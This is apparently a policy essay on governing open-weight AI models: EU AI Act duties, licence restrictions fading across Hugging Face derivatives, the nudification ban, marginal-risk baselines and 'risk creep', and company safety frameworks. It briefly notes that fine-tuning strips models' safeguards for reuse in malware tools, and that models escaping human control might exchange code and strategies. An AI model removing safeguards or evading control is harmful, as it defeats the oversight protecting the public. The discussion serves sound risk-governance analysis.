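One objection is that the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to what the modification does. A fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens can remove a model's safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a rapidly growing group of people who do this and republish the results, which others then build into products such as malware generators. None of these modifiers would come close to counting as a provider under the indicator, while a company that spends months teaching a model Finnish law from trillions of tokens might.

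The Commission has two possible replies. One is that the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model is such a change, however little computing it took. This reading would be legitimate, but it would surprise modifiers who had relied on the figure, and the guidelines give no example of it.

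The other reply is stronger. A developer who publishes weights knows that people will remove the safeguards, so if the model has systemic risk, the developer's own risk assessment should cover their removal. Treating thousands of hobbyists as providers would add little protection, because most would have to produce a copyright policy and a summary of a small dataset, neither of which makes the model safer. This reply is weaker for models below the systemic-risk class, because the Act does not require their developers to assess such risks.

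### What survives of a developer's restrictions

A developer's licence can also forbid dangerous uses and require everyone who passes the model on to keep the same restrictions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how well this works on Hugging Face. They collected records of 2,142,823 repositories in October 2025 and identified just over a million links between a model and one derived from it. They then traced 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions through 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away.

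The visible restrictions disappeared quickly. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of descendant models that still showed them halved every 1.31 steps, leaving about a fifth after three steps. The pattern was broadly similar for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

They also asked how often someone could tell from public information whether any restrictions applied. This was possible for 38 percent of models one step from the original. The share recovered somewhat over the next few steps, then fell to 26 percent at the sixth and 9 percent at the seventh. Missing licence information was the main reason people could not tell, and contradictory or unclear information accounted for a growing part of the remaining cases.

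These figures cover the restrictions that people can see. A restriction may still be legally binding if a careless uploader leaves it off the page, but a person who never sees it is unlikely to follow it. Xu and colleagues classified licences automatically. Their method was fairly accurate compared with human judgements. It missed about 9 percent of the restrictions that people had identified, which is far too few to explain the decline.

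RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, also found that almost 70 percent of models on Hugging Face had no licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that people who built models into applications kept licences written specifically for machine learning only 4.2 percent of the time.

Many popular models are released without use restrictions. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4 percent of the top 500 models had permissive open-source licences, and about a fifth had an acceptable use policy.

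Developers can try to mark a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) discusses fingerprints, hidden signals that could let someone trace a derivative to its source even if the uploader has renamed it. These signals are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the weights. Knowing a model's source would help a host enforce its rules, but it would not make the uploader legally responsible.

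### Does the nudification ban reach stored models?

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned nudification apps, which make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

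According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, a provider can break the ban by placing a system on the market either for the purpose of making such material or without reasonable measures to prevent it. A general image generator can therefore be in breach as well. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

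*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes both new provisions, which prohibit placing on the market, putting into service or using "an AI system". Neither mentions models. On a literal reading, the ban covers a nudification app in a Hugging Face Space but not an image model uploaded only as weights, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that changes what a larger model produces. An adapter made to undress people is useless until someone loads it into an image model and adds a way to enter pictures or prompts.

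The Commission could argue that a download that includes everything needed to run it is effectively an AI system. Some repository pages include code that nearly meets this description. The argument would be much harder to make for an adapter alone, and no court has ruled on either case.

Who is responsible depends partly on whether the hosted tool is a working app or a set of weights. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of nine leading image tools on the site, seven of which would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. If such a tool is a working app, its provider now needs safeguards, and a clear report to Hugging Face could oblige the company to remove it. If it is a set of weights, the person who later builds an app with it is the one who breaks the ban. Someone who uses the tool privately may fall entirely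 outside the AI Act, because the Act's duties for users do not cover personal, non-professional activity, though criminal law may still apply.

Finished apps are not easy to remove either. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online the day the ban took effect, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries.

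## What marginal risk means and why the baseline matters

Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk under a baseline. The assessor has to choose a baseline to represent the world without the release. For example, people faked nude photographs with Photoshop long before anyone could download an image model. Some people who misuse a new image model would have done the same thing with older tools, so only part of the harm they do with it counts towards its marginal risk.

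In January 2025, in the first edition of their review, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by its marginal risk. Under their definition, a release can also lower a risk, which makes sense because defenders can download a model too. Despite this agreement on method, Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

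### Absolute risk, capability and uplift

Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its source. Older industries often set limits on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American standard for aircraft, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit doesn't depend on how safe other manufacturers' planes are.

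Marginal risk can be the same even when the baseline risk is very different. A release might raise the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, or from 20 percent to 20.1 percent. Both are increases of 0.1 percentage points, but a country facing a 20 percent chance has a much bigger problem, which the marginal figure alone doesn't show.

Capability is what a model can do, usually as measured by a test. AI developers mostly set their risk thresholds by capability, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, and use it as a stand-in for risk. It is an imperfect stand-in because a very capable model adds little risk if people can already download another that is just as good. A weaker model might add more risk if it is the first of its kind to run on a phone.

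Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools. Marginal risk also depends on how many people try, what else stands in their way and how much damage they do when they succeed, but people often treat the two as the same because both are differences from a baseline. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 30 percent of them succeed. A model that raises the success rate to 34 percent adds 4 frauds. If publicity about the model also leads 20 more people to try, the total rises from 30 to about 41, so the release adds about 11 frauds with the same uplift.

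### The six steps of an assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The method covers deliberate misuse.

The analyst first specifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding security flaws and writing malware need separate analyses, and a lone hacker works differently from a state. The analyst then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Defences can be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.

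The analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse only after establishing this baseline. A model that reproduces biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and a filter that stops phishing emails may stop them whether a person or a model wrote them. But a new tool can also make a previously adequate defence inadequate. Kapoor and colleagues think AI-generated child abuse imagery could do this by overwhelming the police.

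The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders can adapt, perhaps with the help of open models, and the last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about its risk if they differ on how quickly they expect software companies to fix security flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for security flaws to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could search their own software first, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance. That assumption, made in February 2024, looks much less safe now. Moonshot's decision to reduce K3.1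 Pro's ability to write exploits suggests that at least one developer no longer relies on it.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, where they called the marginal risk considerable. The existing risk was already high, since one Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But someone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and people with no special skill could then use it. Many image models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues saw no realistic way to stop the models spreading, although they thought a crackdown on versions tailored to making such images was feasible.

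Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence on marginal risk. A study can correctly show that a model helps with something harmful without showing that the help is new. Kapoor and colleagues think the debate has been heated partly because researchers covered different steps and made different assumptions.

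They do not present the method as a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against a release's benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also works only for risks that somebody has already identified.

### Five possible baselines

If the baseline is a world without modern AI, the analyst compares the new model with search engines, textbooks and older software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much language models add. One advantage is that some historical data exist for the first estimate.

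Another option is to compare the new model with models from a fixed past year, such as 2023. This gives everyone the same reference point, however many models come out later.

Comparing a release with the best open-weight model now available comes closer to showing what the release changes, because anyone with the hardware can already run that model, without its safeguards if they like. The best closed model may be more capable, but it is a fair baseline only if people can get harmful help past its developer's safeguards, since otherwise attackers can't use those capabilities to do harm.

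The last baseline is the same model behind an interface that its developer controls. Comparing the open model with this baseline isolates the effect of publishing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted version would be safe, because its safeguards can fail too. An analyst therefore has to examine how good those safeguards are.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, also lists human performance and the developer's own previous model as baselines.

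Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, and they count a world with only 2023-level technology as an example. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently state which type they used.

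Choosing a post-AI baseline doesn't settle which existing model to compare against, because the riskiest one available could be an open model or a more capable closed model with unreliable safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote, compares open releases with the best closed models. It recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed those models, standard testing for releases that match them, and a lighter approach for those well below.

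### One release measured four ways

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Without AI, 10 percent of attempts at a harmful task succeed. That rises to 12 percent with the models of 2023, 30 percent with today's best open-weight model and 45 percent with the best closed model. A developer wants to publish a model with which 34 percent of attempts succeed, and a regulator has set a threshold of 5 percentage points.

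| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Margin of the new model | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10% | +24 points | Yes |
| Models of 2023 | 12% | +22 points | Yes |
| Best open-weight model | 30% | +4 points | No |
| Best closed model | 45% | −11 points | No |

The developer and its critics could agree on every measurement here and still disagree about whether the release crosses the threshold. (Strictly, the margins are uplift. They match the change in risk only if the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same.)

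Anyone could already reach 30 percent with the best open model, so 20 points of the 24-point margin come from other developers' work. A pre-AI baseline reasonably measures how far AI as a whole has raised the risk, but it greatly overstates the effect this one release would have.

The figure of −11 means only that the new model is a worse tool than the closed one. Publishing it would not make anyone safer, because attackers who can use the closed model will carry on using it. If the closed model's safeguards hold attackers to a 20 percent success rate, their best alternative is the existing open model at 30 percent, and the margin returns to +4.

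The table leaves out the baseline of the same model behind an interface because the result depends on how well the interface's filters work. Suppose attackers cannot get past the closed model's safeguards. If the new model's filters also work perfectly, attackers fall back on the best open model and succeed 30 percent of the time. If the filters fail completely, attackers succeed 34 percent of the time even without the weights. Publishing the weights therefore adds between 0 and 4 points. But if nobody had published the existing open model, and attackers had only the models of 2023 to fall back on, publishing could add as much as 22 points. The benefit of keeping a model's weights private therefore depends partly on what other developers have already released.

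### Ten releases that each pass

If the regulator uses the best open-weight model as the baseline, the new model becomes the baseline for the next release once it comes out. If ten successive releases each add 4 points, attackers' success rate rises from 30 percent to 70 percent, and none of the releases crosses the 5-point threshold. The success rate is then 58 points higher than it was with the models of 2023.

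The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this pattern "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. It can happen without anyone behaving badly, because each developer can reasonably conclude that its own contribution is small.

A developer could also split a large increase into small releases on purpose. If it had a model with a 42 percent success rate, 12 points above the best open one, it could publish three versions a few weeks apart, each 4 points better than the last. A limit on the size of each step doesn't limit how often developers take one. The number of developers matters for the same reason. If each makes one such release a year, ten developers can raise the baseline as much in one year as a single developer could in ten.

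Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. In the example, the success rate grows only linearly because the threshold is set in percentage points. It would grow exponentially if the regulator allowed each release to raise it by a tenth of its current value. The increases would start at 3 points and get bigger, and the ninth release would take the rate past 70 percent.

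A fixed baseline prevents this. With the models of 2023 as the baseline and the same 5-point threshold, every model above 17 percent exceeds the threshold, no matter how many others came before it. But a margin over a fixed baseline is effectively a limit on total risk. The best open model in the example, at 30 percent, would also have exceeded the threshold, and so would a model that exactly equaled it and gave attackers nothing new.

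### When an equally capable model adds nothing

A model no better than one people can already download can still add to the risk of misuse. Williams and colleagues examined a similar case, in which AI companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones. They found that total misuse stays the same only under certain conditions, and the same conditions apply to a redundant open release.

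Bad actors have to know that the existing model can help them. Williams and colleagues question whether they would, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public and people may just use the best-known model. A release by a famous company, with headlines about how capable the model is, could reach people who had never heard of the more obscure existing model.

Switching to the existing model also has to be easy. It often is, but some models need more computing power or are harder to set up. K3.1 Pro, for example, is far too big for an ordinary computer. If someone published a laptop-sized model that was just as good at one dangerous task, it would appear to add no risk when tested on that task, but it would be very useful to an attacker without a server.

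Finally, the two models must not complement each other. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can use several at once, for instance one that plans well and another that writes better code. Testing each model on its own would not measure what an attacker could do with both.

The invented example shows how much these conditions can matter. Suppose a new model has a 30 percent success rate, the same as the best existing open model, so its margin on paper is zero. Suppose also that a third of attackers don't know about the existing model and still use models from 2023, with a 12 percent success rate. The average success rate is then 24 percent. If the new model gets enough publicity to reach every attacker, the average rises to 30 percent. The release has added 6 percentage points, enough to cross the threshold,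 without any technical advance.

### Accidents and loss of control

Even if all those conditions hold, they only cover misuse. The amount of accidental harm depends on how many people use a flawed model. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. If a flaw harms one user in 100,000, a second model with the same flaw and a million new users will harm about ten more people, however many similar models already exist. The second model adds no harm only if its users would otherwise have used the first.

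Marginal risk is harder to estimate for open-weight models because other developers build on them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the applications built on it. But Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models can lead to more variety, which makes a single flaw less likely to affect everyone at once. So another open model might cause some accidents and still make a simultaneous failure less likely.

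Loss of control fits the comparison worst of all, because a second dangerous model can add almost as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1 percent chance of causing such an event. The chance that at least one model causes it is 1.99 percent with two such models and about 9.6 percent with ten. These figures hold only if the models fail independently. The chance is lower if developers train the models in similar ways and they tend to fail together. But it could also be higher, because models that escaped human control might exchange code and strategies.

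The risk of a model escaping human control also has no obvious pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recognises that this risk, unlike fraud or weapons-building, did not exist before AI.

Concordia AI and Z.AI leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This comparison uses the interface baseline, which assumes the model exists either way and considers only the effect of publishing its weights, so it doesn't support the idea that one more model makes no difference.

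### Who answers for the total

Some people reject the whole marginal-risk approach on moral grounds. They argue that a developer that risks other people's lives should not be excused because its competitors do the same, just as a factory that pours solvent into a river is not excused because a factory upstream does too.

Williams and colleagues give a legal version of the problem. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked in its mine. Some courts would hold all of them liable anyway. Three AI developers could be in the same position if they published equally dangerous models on the same day. Each could point to the other two and report a marginal risk of zero, while the three releases together made attackers much more successful.

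Comparisons with competitors also give developers a reason to be less careful. The least responsible developer sets the baseline, and the others can relax their own safeguards to avoid falling behind. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Raman and colleagues add that the irreversibility of open releases makes it worse, since a baseline made of open models can rise but never fall. They call it bad policy to judge an open release by its margin over earlier open releases. For models that a developer intends to publish, they would set the limits well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to that level.

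European transport regulators have long used a test similar to marginal risk. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This is a limited precedent for open-weight models because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays level or falls, whereas people can go on using old models after a new one is released.

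Still, absolute risk is very hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for calculating their probability. Williams and colleagues accept that a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute figure, and they consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. The difficulty of measuring absolute risk is a good reason to make comparisons, but it does not favour a moving baseline over a fixed one.

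The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons to be wary of a fixed baseline. A developer that held itself to the standards of 2023 could fall behind less careful rivals, and might not be able to maintain those standards without common rules for the industry. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals found a better method that raised their success rate without AI from 10 percent to 20 percent, a regulator using the old figure would wrongly attribute the increase to new models. Competition is less of a concern for a law than for a company's own policy, because a law can bind all the competitors in its market. But a regulator would still have to update the baseline for changes unrelated to AI without including the effects of AI itself.

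The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that refusing a redundant release may prevent very little harm. If millions of people have already downloaded a model, blocking a nearly identical one denies users its improvements and leaves attackers about as capable as before. The irreversibility that worries Raman and colleagues supports this argument, because withholding the new model cannot recall the old one.

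This seems right for a single release that adds nothing, but it does not justify the ten releases in the example, because each one raised attackers' success by 4 points. Refusing the tenth would have prevented as large an increase as refusing the first.

Raman and colleagues would treat a small increase in risk as a reason to test more thoroughly. They would not ban every increase that a test can detect, partly because developers might then stop running sensitive tests. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

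One way to act on these proposals is to report two margins for every release, one over the best current model and one over a baseline from a fixed year. In the example, the margins would be 4 and 22 points for the first release, and 4 and 58 for the tenth. A regulator could then see the total rising, but would still have to decide which developer to stop. If it blocked the tenth release, that developer would lose its product because of a rise caused mostly by others, who had each added just as much and been allowed to publish.

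## Laws and company policies that already compare a model with what is available

Lawmakers and AI companies already compare new models with existing ones, using several of the baselines described above. They mostly use the result to decide how strictly to treat a model. Only one of the rules below, an American export control, used the comparison to decide whether the law applied at all, and the government abandoned that rule before anyone had to comply.

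### The EU's class of most advanced models

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore compares a model's capabilities, rather than its risks, with those of the most advanced models, whether open or closed.

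The AI Act compares models in almost the opposite way to a marginal-risk test. If a developer publishes a model exactly as capable as the best one people can already download, its marginal risk is zero in theory. Under the Act, however, matching the most advanced models is enough to put a model in the strictest class.

Capabilities are hard to compare before a model exists, so the Act also uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold.

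A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because providers reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run begins. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still track the total, in case later training pushes the model over.

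A company that plans to publish a large model can therefore have to notify the Commission months before it has weights to upload. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds more early steps. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

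Signatories must finalise a risk-management framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. They must also complete a full risk assessment and write a report on the model before that date. A marginal-risk test applied on the day of upload would come too late to decide whether any of this work was necessary.

### Arguing a model out of the class

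When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the provider has the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training methods. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption of systemic risk.

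The most obvious argument is that the model lags well behind the frontier. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve. A model trained today might therefore fall outside the class even if it were identical to one that clearly belonged in 2024, and it would be just as useful to an attacker. This is a known weakness of moving baselines, although the law otherwise has little to do with marginal risk.

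Providers cannot keep a model out of the systemic-risk class by citing its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing, though the safeguards can count towards that work. This suits open-weight models particularly well, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

It is less clear how the Commission would treat a dangerous skill that the developer had trained out of a model or never trained into it, such as the exploit-writing that Moonshot trimmed in K3.1 Pro. If the Commission regarded the lack of that skill as a safeguard, it would disregard the lack. If it regarded the lack as a real gap in the model's capabilities, Moonshot could use the gap as evidence, though one gap would probably not be enough for a model that leads all other open-weight models.

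The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the model is treated as having been in the class since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end when the provider receives the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

A provider that wins still has the ordinary duties of anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market, because the comparison with the frontier only moves the model from one tier to another.

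The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, it must conclude from the criteria in Annex XIII that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. These criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

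That figure is hard to apply to open-weight models, because people can often download a model without registering with its developer. The Commission would probably have to rely more on the other criteria. After this kind of designation, the extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months later, but it must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

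### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The class is defined relative to the most advanced models, but the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is fixed until someone changes it. As developers use more computing power, the threshold captures models that are further and further behind the best ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

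The Commission can adjust the threshold or add other benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that it adopts itself. With a higher threshold, providers of mid-range models would not have to argue individually for an exemption. Raising it would also fit the Act's stated aim of regulating the most advanced models more strictly. But companies need to know which rules will apply before they spend months on training, and frequent changes would make that harder.

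There is also a safety argument for leaving the threshold alone. Even if a fixed threshold measures the frontier poorly, it does not relax automatically as everyone's models get more capable. A marginal-risk threshold would require the same choice between a fixed and a moving baseline, but a developer can calculate training compute much more easily than risk.

### Security duties and the best downloadable model

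The Code's Commitment 6 comes much closer to a marginal-risk test. Signatories promise to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release, with measures such as encryption, access controls and checks on staff. But a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

The reasoning behind the exemption is that a thief who steals a weaker model gains little if a stronger one is freely available. It sensibly excludes models that only equal the best open one. A company also no longer has to protect its own model from theft once it has published the weights.

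Every improvement in open-weight models therefore reduces the number of closed models that companies must protect. If the general score cited earlier were the only test, K3.1 Pro's lag of about three months would let signatories drop these protections for many older closed models.

However, a general score should not settle whether a company can claim the exemption, because a closed model could be worse than K3.1 Pro at most things and still be better at writing exploits. Commitment 6 refers only to "capabilities" and does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. Under the Code, signatories are to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, a company should claim the exemption only if the downloadable model is better in every area that matters for the risk.

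The exemption also covers only security. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when they choose safety measures, such as refusals and filters. The Code often implies a comparison without naming a baseline. For instance, it includes models that significantly lower "the barriers to entry" for people who want biological weapons, but a company could measure this against the internet of 2020 or against last month's best model.

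### Comparing a model with one that has passed an assessment

Another provision of the Code uses a safer baseline. A signatory can avoid some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so its model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

Normally, the reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received the report. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models and for any others on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Open weights alone would often not be enough, because a download rarely includes a full account of how the developer trained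 the model.

The signatory then has to meet three conditions. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible errors or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Nothing else known about the model, including its safeguards, may suggest a material increase in risk.

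A company that meets the conditions does not have to hire independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers the usual free access after release. It also may not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. It must still send the AI Office a justification, so the burden of proof is on the company. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

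Comparing a new model with a reference model that must have acceptable risks is a better design than comparing it with the riskiest model on the market, because a reckless competitor cannot lower the standard by publishing something dangerous. It also limits how much small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. A company that skipped parts of the assessment for its new model arguably cannot use that model as the next reference, so it would have to go back to one that went through the whole process.

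One weak point is that a model can also serve as a reference if it was on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, even if nobody had assessed it in this way. The only protection is that the signatory must have no other reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable.

The provision would rarely excuse an open release just because a closed model was equally capable. The Code lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk. If a company keeps one model behind an interface and publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the two differ in the ways that the third condition covers.

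Both provisions apply only to companies that already have duties under the Act. A company that qualifies for the Commitment 6 exemption can spend less on security, and one with a suitable reference model can avoid outside evaluations. In both cases, a commercial upload still counts as placing the model on the market.

### American rules

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. It considered the additional risks and benefits of publishing weights, compared with closed models and other existing technology.

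The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. In effect, anyone who wanted restrictions had to supply the evidence for them. The report was only advisory.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a binding export rule on AI chips and model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to many countries if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the most capable open-weight model.

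A developer could have published a model better than every closed one without a licence, because the exemption for published weights involved no comparison. The exemption for weaker closed models did compare them with available models, using the same logic as Commitment 6, which came out six months later. Stopping a company from exporting a closed model would have achieved little if foreigners could download a better one.

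This rule is the nearest precedent for a comparative trigger because the comparison determined whether the control applied at all. The precedent is narrow because the rule concerned closed weights, and very few companies could afford to train a model above the threshold. Those companies had expert staff and could run extensive tests before exporting anything, unlike an individual who uploads a modified model.

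In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody learned how well the rule worked.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

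The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer does not have to count the risk from a model repeating instructions in a public textbook, but the exception does not apply if the only other source of those instructions is another AI model.

California therefore uses a pre-AI baseline, at least for information. A developer cannot excuse a model's answer by pointing out that an earlier model already gave it. The exception also covers only information that a model outputs. A chatbot that works out why someone's experiment keeps failing may be doing more than repeating public information, even if every fact it uses is in a library.

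In practice, the developer first makes this judgement when it writes its framework. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could challenge the judgement in court. A developer that relies on the exception has fewer risks to address, but the law still applies to it because coverage depends on training compute.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code.

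### What the companies promise

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The companies write these policies themselves and mostly judge their own compliance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still described it as the foundation of its approach. Several other companies' policies have changed more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier policy that relied heavily on marginal risk. The comparisons in these policies differ considerably.

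| Policy | Baseline | What a favourable comparison can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | Weaker safeguards, but still stronger than the other developer's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | A lower level of security |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools and information, including open-weight models | A lower estimate of the model's dangerous capabilities |
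| Anthropic, July 2026 | The risks that other companies' models pose | A decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry |
| Meta, 2026 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | The harm falls outside the framework |

Under its own policy, OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's. No outside body has to agree with its assessment.

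Google DeepMind's clause is mainly about protecting weights from theft, so its reasoning resembles the EU's Commitment 6. The company has since published version 3.1 of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the new version raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals, but still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

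Anthropic has made the largest shift towards comparison. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

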